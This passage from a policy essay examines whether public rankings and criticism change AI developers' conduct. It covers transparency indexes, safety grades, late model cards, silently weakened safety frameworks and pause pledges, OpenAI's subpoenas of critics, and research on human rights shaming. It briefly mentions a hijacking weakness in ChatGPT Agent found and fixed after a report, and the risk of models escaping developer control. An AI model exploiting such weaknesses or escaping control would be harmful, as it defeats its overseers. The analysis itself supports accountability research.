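(In one passage the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28.) The average for the six companies is still higher than in 2023, despite the harder questions. But AI21 Labs and Amazon account for most of the original gain. The average for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, the companies that matter most for frontier AI, rose only from about 45 to 52, then fell to 38.

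Some of the decline reflected a real drop in disclosure. OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta described which behaviours it restricted in its Llama 2 model but published nothing similar for Llama 4. Google declined to disclose information on 30 indicators and gave reasons for some of them, such as the risk that competitors could work out its methods.

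Disclosure about computing power shows how an earlier gain can be reversed when companies have more to lose by sharing information. The average score on that topic had fallen from 51% to 26% by 2025, and it was 12% without IBM and Writer, which disclosed everything. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero. The fall is not a precise measure because the indicators and companies had changed, but it fits the industry's situation at the time. Companies were spending far more on computing and had more reason to hide their plans from rivals.

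IBM's total score rose from 64 to 95 in the same period, and Writer's from 56 to 72. Both sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know how a model was made before building it into their own products. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy, so disclosure probably helps its sales. Wan and colleagues noted that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished near the middle, and suggested that large companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little reason to aim high. If so, a ranking may get them to disclose only enough to stay out of the lowest places.

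### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades a wider range of conduct. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected public evidence and sent each company a 35-question survey. Outside experts each graded only the areas they knew about, against an absolute standard. The institute then averaged the grades within each area and across all six areas.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
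|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI lost its C+ in July 2026 with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 cutoff. It would probably have kept the C+ if one reviewer had marked it a full grade higher in one area. Z.ai went from D to F and back to D within a year, more likely because the index and the evidence changed than because the company changed its conduct twice.

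The clearest improvement came between the first two editions, when all five American and British-based developers in the first index, including Google DeepMind, scored higher. But the institute had revised its indicators, and companies had promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Meta published its first framework that month, and would probably have done so whatever grade it had received in December.

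Developers later adopted several practices that the institute had found lacking. Besides its fuller framework, Meta was by July 2026 paying outsiders to find faults related to catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. The institute listed these as progress, but it was not the only body asking for them. Wan and colleagues note that Google's new section on harmful manipulation matches a risk named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

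The institute has had less success with requests that would constrain a company's main business. In July 2026, six of the nine companies failed on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and none scored above a D+. The leading companies had also weakened their pledges to pause.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the 2026 survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and xAI failed to respond for the first time since the index began. Not answering can lower a company's grade because responding is one of the indicators and because the survey covers practices that are otherwise hard to see. Some of the drop in xAI's grade may therefore reflect missing information. But the institute also found that xAI had no meaningful safety team and had not tested whether its models could automate AI research, and both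 are more serious problems than an unanswered survey.

The survey also shows a limit of the institute's power. A company that expects a bad grade can stop cooperating, and xAI seems to have lost little by doing so. It had never ranked higher than fourth, and its customers could already read about its failings in the press.

### The promises made to the White House

Wang and colleagues scored companies on their promises to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for large AI developers, took the top six places. Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Some other signatories hardly develop models of their own, so promises about protecting model weights did not apply well to them.

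The scores cover only the end of 2024, so they cannot show whether companies changed because of the promises or, later, because of the scores.

The weakest result was on the protection of model weights, for which only five of the 16 companies had published any relevant evidence by the end of 2024. In the 2025 transparency index, eight of 13 companies disclosed how they prevented theft of their main model's weights. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to their own work, because some companies made new disclosures while being scored.

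The two studies covered different companies and used different standards, so the rise from five to eight is not a trend. It is still useful evidence, because companies supposedly could not discuss security openly. Anthropic and Google cited confidentiality or security elsewhere in the index, yet both disclosed enough to earn a point. But a description of security measures does not show that they would stop a capable thief. Building better defences costs far more than describing the existing ones, and neither study tested whether any company had improved its defences.

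### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and called it the company's most intelligent yet. It did not publish a model card, although it had promised governments that it would report publicly on the safety of its most capable models. TechCrunch reported on 3 April that the card was missing. Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

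Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 13 days after the TechCrunch report and before the model was generally available. Experts complained that the card contained very little about dangerous capabilities, and Google added more information at the end of the month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its promise.

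The timing suggests that criticism led Google to publish the card sooner. Google had always said that a card was coming, so it would probably have published one anyway, but weeks later and with less detail. Google may also have become more prompt. When it released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card the same day, though European rules for general-purpose models were in force by then and gave it another reason to be on time.

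OpenAI responded more firmly to a similar complaint. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and told reporters that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In May it opened a web page with safety test results for several models. The page partly met the demand for more information, but OpenAI had refused to publish a system card, which would have taken very little work to write.

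### xAI's missed deadline

xAI was among the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft on 10 February, which applied only to unspecified future models, and said that it would release a revised version within three months. That deadline passed on 10 May. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed, and TechCrunch reported the failure on 13 May.

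In July xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, which employees of rival developers rarely do. On 20 August xAI published the framework, 102 days late, and a model card for Grok 4, six weeks after the model's release.

EU law explains the timing better than criticism does, though criticism may have helped. xAI had ignored its critics for most of the summer. On 31 July it agreed to sign the safety and security chapter of the European code of practice, and the EU's obligations for such models began to apply on 2 August. A company preparing to satisfy European officials would have needed a framework anyway.

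The document also seems to have changed little inside the company. Almost a year later, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking the framework's danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. The watchdogs had received the finished framework they asked for, so a monitor that marked the request as complete in August 2025 would have missed this more important failure.

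### Trackers that test products

By 2026 several groups were publishing comparisons based on tests of the products themselves. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, has a security leaderboard. Gray Swan, a security company, tests how AI agents behave, and Artificial Analysis compares models mainly on their abilities, speed and price. These comparisons could reproduce some of the conditions that made the face-analysis audit effective. They give each product a number and name competitors together, and a company cannot improve its result by publishing a better policy.

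No developer appears to have said publicly that it fixed a fault because it appeared on one of these lists. That is weak evidence that the lists have failed, since companies change their models constantly and seldom explain each change. A tracker could make its influence easier to see by publishing a fault on a known date and repeating the same test on the next version. It should also keep some tests secret, or developers may train their models to pass the published ones.

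Private reports have led to documented repairs. In 2025 CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could succeed about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses within one business day of receiving the report, and described the episode publicly that September. The repair was urgent and took little effort, and OpenAI would have wanted to make it even if CAISI could not have published anything.

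### The cases compared

The table brings together the main requests, with a rough estimate, made with hindsight, of what each would have cost the company.

| What critics asked for | Likely cost | What happened | Time taken | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors by face-analysis software on darker-skinned women | Low, perhaps negative | All three named companies improved | 66 to 190 days after private notice | Companies were improving their software anyway |
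| An end to police sales of facial recognition | Moderate | IBM left the market; Amazon and Microsoft stopped or paused sales | Over two years | Mass protests in 2020 |
| More disclosure about foundation models in general | Mostly low | Average score rose 21 points, then fell 17 | 7 months, then 19 | New methods, questions and companies |
| Access to training data | High, because of lawsuits | Score fell from 20% to 7% | 7 months | New mix of companies |
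| Evidence of how companies protect model weights | Low to describe, high to improve | Eight of 13 companies described their measures | About a year | Different companies and standards |
| A fuller safety framework from Meta | Low | Meta published one | Within 7 months of a D grade | Legal deadlines in Europe and the US |
| A credible plan for controlling superhuman AI | Very high | No grade above D+ | Not achieved by July 2026 | Technical difficulty, competition |
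| A model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Low | Google published a thin card, then added to it | 13 days after the press report | Google had already planned one |
| A system card for GPT-4.1 | Low | OpenAI refused | – | OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model |
| A finished safety framework from xAI | Low | xAI published one | 99 days after the press report | European rules |

The pattern broadly fits the decision rule's prediction that publicity gets developers to make changes that burden them little, but not changes that burden them a lot. The best support comes from comparing topics within the transparency index. In 2024 the same researchers asked the same companies 100 questions at the same time, with the same publicity to follow. The companies became much more open about their usage and behaviour policies but remained secretive about training data that could get them sued. Differences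 in how much attention the index received cannot explain that contrast, but differences in how much disclosure would burden the companies can.

OpenAI's refusal over GPT-4.1 and the later fall in transparency show that developers won't always publish a document just because it takes little effort. Even a small effort may not seem worthwhile if few customers or employees care that the document is missing. Some documents also take more than a small effort to produce.

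The table is weaker evidence about burdensome changes. Some would be very hard for any company to make, such as producing a convincing plan to control AI more capable than people. Others were too vague for anyone to say when a company had complied. A public request to delay one named release until the developer fixed one specified fault would be a better test, but none of the monitors' requests in the table took that form.

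Companies' own accounts could also help to separate the effect of publicity from other causes. Bommasani and colleagues describe a study by Kogen of an earlier index, which ranked technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the rankers' internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Similar interviews at AI developers could establish who proposed a new framework, whether anyone cited a bad grade when arguing for it, and whether the lawyers had already told the company to write one.

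## What targets do instead of complying

When reporters asked for a system card for GPT-4.1, OpenAI at least refused openly. Other ways of not complying are harder to recognise:

- **Substitution:** the target improves only the conduct that critics watch, sometimes at the expense of the rest.
- **Cosmetic change:** the target alters its documents or its scores but not its conduct.
- **Ignoring the critic:** the target says nothing, or sends a reply with no content.
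- **Attacking the critic:** the target disputes the critic's competence, motives or funding, or makes criticism more expensive to produce.

These are all ways to avoid paying *C* in the decision rule, *s* × Σ(*r* × *L*) > *C*. A company that ignores its critics is betting that *r* is low, meaning that few people will act on the criticism. A cosmetic change lowers *r* by satisfying some of the people who would have acted, and an attack lowers *s* if it persuades people that the finding is wrong. Substitution lets the target make a cheaper change than the one its critics most wanted.

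### Better elections, but no less terror

The best-known evidence of substitution comes from human rights. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) studied what 145 governments did after international criticism between 1975 and 2000. Its index counted how many of three sources had criticised a country in a given year: Amnesty International, the UN Commission on Human Rights, and Newsweek and The Economist, which together counted as one source.

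Hafner-Burton then looked at two outcomes, usually a year later. Political terror, which covers killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, ran from 0 to 8. Abuse of political rights, such as rigging elections or banning parties, ran from 0 to 6. A plus sign in the table means more abuse.

| Effect of one more source of criticism | Political terror | Abuse of political rights |
|---|---|---|
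| Main model, one year later | +0.055, could be chance | −0.019, could be chance |
| Adjusted for how critics choose targets | +0.166, could be chance | −0.123, borderline |
| Five years later | +0.206, unlikely to be chance | −0.071, borderline |

Amnesty's publicity on its own was followed by a statistically significant but tiny increase in terror. Moving from no Amnesty publicity to the largest amount in the data raises the predicted terror score for the next year by about 0.1. The results are clearer for particular abuses, each scored from 0 to 2. Each extra source of criticism was associated with a torture score 0.047 points higher and a disappearances score 0.029 points higher, and neither result is likely to be due to chance.

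But critics do not pick their targets at random. If Amnesty tends to criticise governments that are about to become more violent, violence will follow criticism even if criticism has no effect. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, which should influence how much criticism a country attracts but not otherwise affect how it treats its people. For terror, she used the size of the armed forces and how often the country failed to vote in the UN General Assembly.

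These instruments predicted criticism only weakly. Their F statistic, the usual measure of this, was 6.8, and the strictest threshold Hafner-Burton cites is about 20, so she advises particular caution about the terror result. The size of the army is also a doubtful instrument, because a government with more soldiers has more people to carry out repression. The instruments for political rights passed the threshold, but they included foreign aid, which donors can use to pressure a government directly.

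The study is fairly good evidence that criticism did not reduce terror in general. It is much weaker evidence that criticism increased it.

Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for the mixed record. Some leaders want to improve but can change a law more easily than they can control the police, prison guards or militias. Others deliberately substitute, holding an election to ease foreign pressure and then terrorising voters to avoid losing it.

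Nigeria had both kinds of leader. General Sani Abacha, who seized power in 1993, held local elections under foreign pressure while his forces jailed critics and frightened people away from the polls. His government also issued a book and a video blaming foreign propaganda for the country's bad reputation. Olusegun Obasanjo, who became president after Abacha's death, dismissed senior officers and opened inquiries into past abuses. But within months of the transition, almost 1,000 people had died in local and ethnic fighting that he could not stop. Hafner-Burton acknowledges that the statistical data cannot distinguish between the two governments.

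### When two trends are not substitution

Even if criticism did cause both better elections and more terror, the elections need not have caused the terror. *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, by Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2020), explains what a claim of substitution has to show. In simplified form, the total effect of criticism on terror is

*d* + (*a* × *b*)

where *a* is the effect of criticism on elections, *b* is the effect of better elections on terror, and *d* is the effect of criticism on terror by any other route.

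Suppose criticism improves elections by 0.5 points and raises terror by 0.2. If *d* is zero, then *b* is 0.4 and the government is making up for its concession with violence. But if the criticism itself angers the government into 0.2 points more terror, *b* is zero and there is no substitution. A study that reports only the two trends cannot distinguish these cases. Strezhnev and colleagues re-examined two prominent findings of substitution, using data that Hafner-Burton and Yonatan Lupu had shared, and judged the evidence weak in both.

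Later research has found that criticism helps under some conditions. Amanda Murdie and David Davis studied about 130 states between 1992 and 2004, and OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* summarises their results. Criticism by human rights organisations did nothing by itself, but it improved conditions when other governments, international bodies or outside individuals joined in, or when the country had many rights groups of its own. Outside pressure mattered more than local groups. This fits the argument that a critic needs an audience with leverage, although other governments may join in when they see that a regime is ready to give way.

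*J'Accuse!* (Krain, 2012) was more hopeful about the worst atrocities, finding that ongoing mass killings from 1976 to 2008 became less severe after criticism by Amnesty, the Northern media and the UN commission. A later study, described in Peace Science Digest, found a benefit only in politicides, in which the killers choose victims for their politics rather than their ethnicity or religion. It estimated that one Amnesty report would raise the chance of a hypothetical politicide becoming less severe to 66.5%, from 63% without a report, so a decline was already likely. The evidence review in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming* also found mixed results, and little evidence about which conditions matter.

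AI developers have many opportunities for substitution. A company under pressure to test its models for longer before release could use them internally during the extra weeks, when almost nobody outside the company can see what the models do. It could also move staff from ungraded research to writing the documents that graders read. The closest evidence so far is the face-analysis software that became accurate at the audited task but not at estimating age, and it is only suggestive.

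Before it publishes anything, a monitor that wants to detect substitution needs to measure some conduct it has not asked companies to improve. If testing before release then gets longer while monitoring of internal use gets worse, it will at least have a record of both trends. To show that one caused the other, it would need evidence such as a budget or a staff member's account showing that the company moved people from monitoring to testing.

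### What the changelogs leave out

A developer can easily change its safety framework without changing anything else it does. It can also publish an ambitious framework, get credit for it, and weaken it later. Most readers will learn of the revision from the company's own announcement or changelog.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) checked how complete these accounts are. Twelve developers had published frameworks. Zhu collected every public version that could be retrieved, then traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions from seven of the developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the company is bound, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not.

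Eight of the pairs came with some account from the company. They contained 392 material changes, including new commitments:

| What a reader of the company's account would learn | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this commitment changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only that something of this kind changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

On Zhu's strict reading, 64% of the changes were silent, meaning the developer's account did not clearly identify them. On the lenient reading, which accepts a vague mention, 30% were. xAI published no account for any of its four revisions, so these figures exclude it.

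Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The companies also added 173 commitments, which makes this less damning. With the additions included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. But some additions replaced lost commitments, and a new commitment to hold a meeting does not make up for the loss of a commitment to withhold a dangerous model.

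Companies were also less clear about changes that weakened their rules than about changes that strengthened them. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient standard, the two rates were almost equal, so the difference comes from vague mentions, where a company names the subject of a change without admitting that it has loosened the rule.

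In its 2025 revision, for example, Google DeepMind removed the figure and the dates from one of its danger thresholds, which had been AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version refers only to "historical rates", and the announcement described the company's definitions as "sharpened". An outsider could have compared the 2x figure with an estimate like METR's of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but now the company can decide for itself what counts as substantial.

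Other edits were smaller. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to every twelve and described the change in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence". OpenAI made its commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access discretionary, and did not mention this in any of the 12 items in its changelog. Meta replaced a file without changing its version number, and the new text no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones available.

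Zhu's figures depend on many judgements about how to code the data. A version of Claude, Anthropic's model, made most of them first, using Zhu's codebook. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and, after further runs by the model, re-examined 249 disputed ones. No other person coded the data independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows and agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went. They agreed much less on whether the company had announced the change, and this level of agreement was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

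In the re-examination, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Readers can reasonably rely on the finding that most changes are not clearly announced, but much less on the exact share that goes unmentioned.

The model that coded the changes was made by Anthropic, whose own two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. There is no obvious sign that it favored the company. Without Anthropic, the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them falls from 75% to 67%, so the coding made Anthropic look worse than the other companies. Human coders should still repeat the work, and Zhu has published the materials they would need.

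The study does not show why companies made these edits, or whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. A laboratory's written rules can be stricter or looser than its actual practice. The study also does not compare these companies with other industries, whose changelogs may be no better. Monitors who grade only the latest version of a company's rules will miss earlier weakening and use the weakened rules as their baseline.

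The easiest remedy is a marked-up copy showing every deletion and insertion. Anthropic publishes one for most of its revisions, but not for its largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. On the strict reading, 58 of the 86 material changes in that revision were unannounced. Zhu wants the law to require companies to list each material change and its direction. California already requires a justification for material modifications, and the European code of practice asks for a changelog saying how and why a framework changed, but a company can satisfy either provision with a general explanation.

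### Pledges to pause

The most important commitments to be weakened were promises to stop. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Its 2024 revision allowed the chief executive and another senior official to approve faster interim measures instead. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account. Version 2.2 still promised to pause training in some cases, such as when a new model matched one that needed stronger security and that security was not ready.

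Version 3.0, published in 2026, removed that promise. One of its remaining commitments to delay applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This time the company explained itself at length, saying that it wanted unilateral commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment" and that the industry would have to deal with other risks together.

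OpenAI made a related change to its framework in 2025 and disclosed it in the changelog. The revised framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind's 2025 revision lets the company consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. Earlier that year, the company had argued that one developer's security measures lose much of their value to society unless the rest of the field adopts similar ones. Meta's old framework ruled out releasing a model rated high risk. The new one permits release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, and Meta's changelog recorded the switch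 from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index called these changes "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. That criticism does not adequately answer the companies' argument about competitors, which is much weaker for accidents than for misuse. If a model that helps people make weapons is already on sale elsewhere, withholding a second one prevents less harm. But a model that might escape its developer's control adds to the danger even if many similar models exist, and a company that paused to fix it would reduce that danger even if nobody else paused.

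Anthropic's explanation was also more useful than silence. If the company would not have kept its promise under pressure, regulators and the public were better off knowing that in advance.

Monitors may have unintentionally contributed to the retreat. Scoring developers on whether they keep their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, because breaking a promise to pause is more embarrassing than never having made one. There is no direct evidence that this motivated any of the four companies, and competition is enough to explain the retreat. But graders can avoid the problem by also scoring the strength of each commitment and recording a withdrawn commitment as a loss.

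### Waiting for the story to pass

Ignoring criticism is easy, especially for people at the top of large organisations. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, draws on research suggesting that politicians become hardened to criticism because they hear it every day. Business leaders have public relations staff, and can tell themselves that the market leaves them no choice. Both groups are also good at telling supporters one thing and the public another.

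Snyder thinks criticism is more likely to reach such people indirectly, through their families, colleagues or customers. Other companies may also press an offender to give in, to protect the industry's reputation or because the offender is gaining an unfair advantage. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic applied this kind of pressure when they criticised xAI over its missing system card.

A company that doesn't respond publicly may still respond internally. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He said companies had shown little interest in taking part at first, but more than half now answer. Tegmark has an obvious interest in believing this, and a company can answer a survey without changing anything else. But internal effects are plausible, and a monitor that counts only public replies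 will miss them.

In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, states examine one another's human rights records. The state under review must declare which recommendations it supports, so it can't easily stay silent. By one count, governments had at least partly carried out 48% of the recommendations they accepted and 19% of those they did not after about two and a half years. Acceptance may have helped, but governments also accept recommendations they already planned to carry out.

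### Friends, rivals and backlash

The same review offers the best evidence on whether it matters who makes a criticism. *The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) sorts 41,066 recommendations from the review's first 20 sessions into three levels of severity. Governments accepted 96% of the mildest, which offered praise or asked for very little, and 84% of the middle group. They accepted 56% of the most demanding, which asked for a specific change in behaviour.

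Terman and Voeten then compared recommendations of similar severity on similar subjects. They measured how close two governments were by how similarly they voted at the UN. Targets accepted recommendations 6 percentage points more often when the reviewer was one standard deviation closer to them, a typical amount of variation between pairs of countries. For the most demanding recommendations, the difference was 8 points. Governments were also 5 points more likely to accept a recommendation from a country that sold them weapons. Military alliances made a difference only in some versions of the analysis, and the results for foreign aid were unstable.

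Closer governments also made milder recommendations, with the same one-step increase in closeness lowering the average severity of a reviewer's recommendations by 0.13 on the three-point scale. When Tunisia came up for review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke used their time to congratulate it on its human rights record. Japan, a donor, called it a model of democracy. Less than three years later, a popular uprising overthrew Tunisia's president.

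A friend may phrase a demand more tactfully than a rival in ways that a three-level scale doesn't capture, so wording could explain some of the friend's advantage. Accepting a recommendation is also only a promise, and Terman and Voeten did not test whether governments treated people better afterwards.

They explain the pattern by what the critic stands to gain or lose. A rival gains from making the target look bad, so the target can dismiss its complaint as politics. A friend risks a useful relationship by criticising, which makes its concern more believable and its displeasure more damaging. Rochelle Terman told UChicago News that governments therefore criticise most often where criticism is least likely to help.

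Criticism can also make matters worse. Snyder argues that people defend their group when outsiders appear to condemn it, and that local leaders can use the resulting anger to win support. British churches in Kenya tried to end female genital cutting in the 1920s and 1930s. In one district, where the clergy discussed the practice with their congregations, the rate had fallen to 35% by the end of the century. In another, where they relied on shaming and expulsion from the church, it remained around 60%. Two districts are too few to prove that the method made the difference, since they may also have differed in schooling or income.

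Criticism from friendly countries can still provoke a backlash, as it did in Uganda. When its parliament considered harsh penalties for homosexuality, Western donors condemned the bill and some suspended aid. In *State shaming often ineffective*, an interview published by the Stanford research centre CISAC, Terman said that this pressure turned the bill into a symbol of independence. President Yoweri Museveni, who seems to have preferred a compromise, signed it in front of the international media. The constitutional court later struck the law down because parliament had lacked a quorum, so the government could drop it without appearing to give in. Terman concludes that criticism works best when the target is a close ally and already accepts the principle.

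Few people identify with an AI company as strongly as they do with a country or religion, so criticising one is more likely to start a dispute about principle than a popular backlash. Anthropic already accepts that AI could be catastrophic, so a critic can hold it to its own words. But Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, told Axios that the AI Safety Index penalises open models, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. A lower grade will probably not persuade a company that rejects the standard. The index's publisher would do better to show which safeguards an open-weight developer could adopt and how many points each would earn.

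Snyder also recommends criticising actions instead of character, consulting local insiders, and comparing a country with its own past instead of its neighbours. Monitors of AI developers can easily follow most of this advice. The advice against comparison with others may not suit them, because such comparisons helped to improve Welsh schools and Wisconsin hospitals. Snyder bases it mainly on psychology and on examples where criticism touched a group's identity, and AI companies seem more like hospitals than like those groups.

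### OpenAI's subpoenas

Mistral disputed a method, but in 2025 OpenAI used its legal powers against critics. It was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, who was trying to stop it from restructuring its business. OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas, legally binding demands for documents and other evidence, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company or its plans.

Nathan Calvin described his subpoena publicly that October. He is the general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI laws and had been supporting California's bill on frontier AI safety. He said a sheriff's deputy had delivered the subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. It covered his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

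OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, the watchdog that caught xAI missing its deadline. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees the group had talked to about the restructuring. He also said that insurers later refused to cover the group because of the dispute.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a different account. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to find out who was funding the groups that opposed it. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said that deputies often deliver them. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

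OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was secretly paying groups to attack it, since he owned a competitor and such groups would not have been independent critics. He had openly given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, so it was not absurd to wonder about others. But a request for donation records would have answered the question. OpenAI also asked for messages about a state law and lists of journalists, which had much less to do with Musk's money. The Midas Project was also an unlikely front for Musk because it had criticized his company xAI. The breadth of the requests is the best evidence for Calvin's interpretation, although lawyers in large cases often ask for more than they need.

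OpenAI could easily afford the lawyers, while a nonprofit with a few employees had to find counsel and divert staff from its work. A monitor's sources may also stop talking if they fear the company will obtain their messages. Both effects reduce *s*, because some findings are never published.

The subpoenas also drew attention to the critics and objections from OpenAI's own staff. Joshua Achiam, who led the company's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and said he might be risking his career by saying so. In 2026 the Midas Project was still running a public log of edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. It is much harder to know how many smaller groups decided not to start similar work.

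Monitors can prepare for this sort of attack by publishing a full list of donors, refusing money from developers and their owners, keeping confidential sources' names out of routine messages, and arranging legal help and insurance before they need it. A group that has disclosed its funding gives a company less excuse to demand the rest of its files.

### Critics who are hard to dismiss

A developer can most easily dismiss critics who would gain from its failure, such as competitors, or who want its main business to stop. The Future of Life Institute is partly in the latter group, since it campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, and Axios noted that several of its graders share its concerns about advanced AI. The grades could still be right, but a company can respond by talking about the institute's politics instead of its own conduct. The institute could test this objection by adding some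 experts who oppose a prohibition and publishing the two groups' grades side by side. If both groups gave xAI an F, it would be hard for the company to blame the grade on the institute's politics.

A company finds it harder to dismiss critics who have helped it or depend on its success, such as current employees, large customers and reviewers who have previously agreed with it. METR's judgement that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold was harder to dismiss because METR had also accepted that the overall risk was low. Anthropic could hardly portray Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who supported him as enemies of AI research. But a company may believe such a critic and still find the remedy too expensive.

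A reviewer's closeness to its target is less useful if it makes the reviewer leave things out. The UN figures give a rough idea of how much omission would cancel the benefit. If a distant government makes 100 demanding recommendations and the target accepts 56%, it wins 56 promises. A closer government with an acceptance rate of 64% needs to make about 88 to match that. If it omits more than roughly one in eight of the serious problems, it wins fewer promises than the distant government. Companies are not governments and problems differ in importance, but the advantage of being trusted looks small enough for a little self-censorship to cancel it.

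The World Bank's Doing Business ranking shows how much damage can result when a body depends on those it ranks. Statutory independence does not fully protect a body either, since the American inspectors general who lost their jobs in 2025 had it. For AI developers, it would be sensible to have both a reviewer inside the company, who can find out what happened, and a critic with no access to lose, who can press the point in public. Murdie and Davis's results support combining a critic with other sources of pressure, though they do not test this arrangement.

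A company could help find out whether closeness is making METR or any other reviewer too gentle. It could give the same evidence to a second reviewer who will never work with the company again, and ask both to list the serious problems before they see each other's work. If the regular reviewer's list were consistently shorter, the company and the public would have good reason to worry about the relationship.

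## Whether publicity works without a penalty behind it

A second reviewer can confirm that a problem is serious, but the company may still decide that fixing it would cost too much. Sceptics think only a penalty can change that decision. They argue that wherever publicity seems to have worked, the target changed because it feared punishment from someone with the power to impose it. Without that threat, they think, publishing the same findings would have achieved almost nothing.

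Much of the evidence fits the objection that publicity works only with a penalty behind it. OSHA could fine the employers who read its press releases, bribery in Vietnam fell most among firms whose home governments enforced the law, and Chinese city officials depended on their superiors for promotion. But almost every organisation is subject to some law, so a sceptic could find a possible penalty behind any success. The objection holds only if fear of the penalty caused the change.

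Adding a sanction to the decision rule makes the disagreement clearer. The target changes if

*s* × Σ(*r* × *L*) + *q* × *F* > *C*

where *F* is the cost of the sanction and *q* is the chance, in the target's judgement, that somebody will impose it. Sceptics think that staff, customers and investors threaten so little that everything before the plus sign is close to zero. Even if they are right, publicity can still matter by raising *q*. If a published finding raises the chance of a $300 million fine from 5% to 15%, it adds $30 million to the threat, although the publisher cannot fine anyone.

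The evidence comes from three different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Examples | What the target fears |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity with no penalty in sight | Wisconsin's hospital report, the face-analysis audit | Embarrassment and the loss of staff, customers or investors |
| Publicity that another body can act on | Ratings of Chinese cities | The same, plus a sanction from that other body |
| Publicity by a body that also punishes | OSHA's press releases, England's hospital ratings | The same, plus a sanction from the publisher |

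Hospitals in Wisconsin worked harder on maternity care after a public report, although no regulator had attached a penalty to it and patients did not leave. This is enough to refute the strictest form of the objection, that publicity never works without a penalty. It is harder to say how much a penalty adds, and whether expensive changes ever happen without one.

### English hospitals and the threat of the sack

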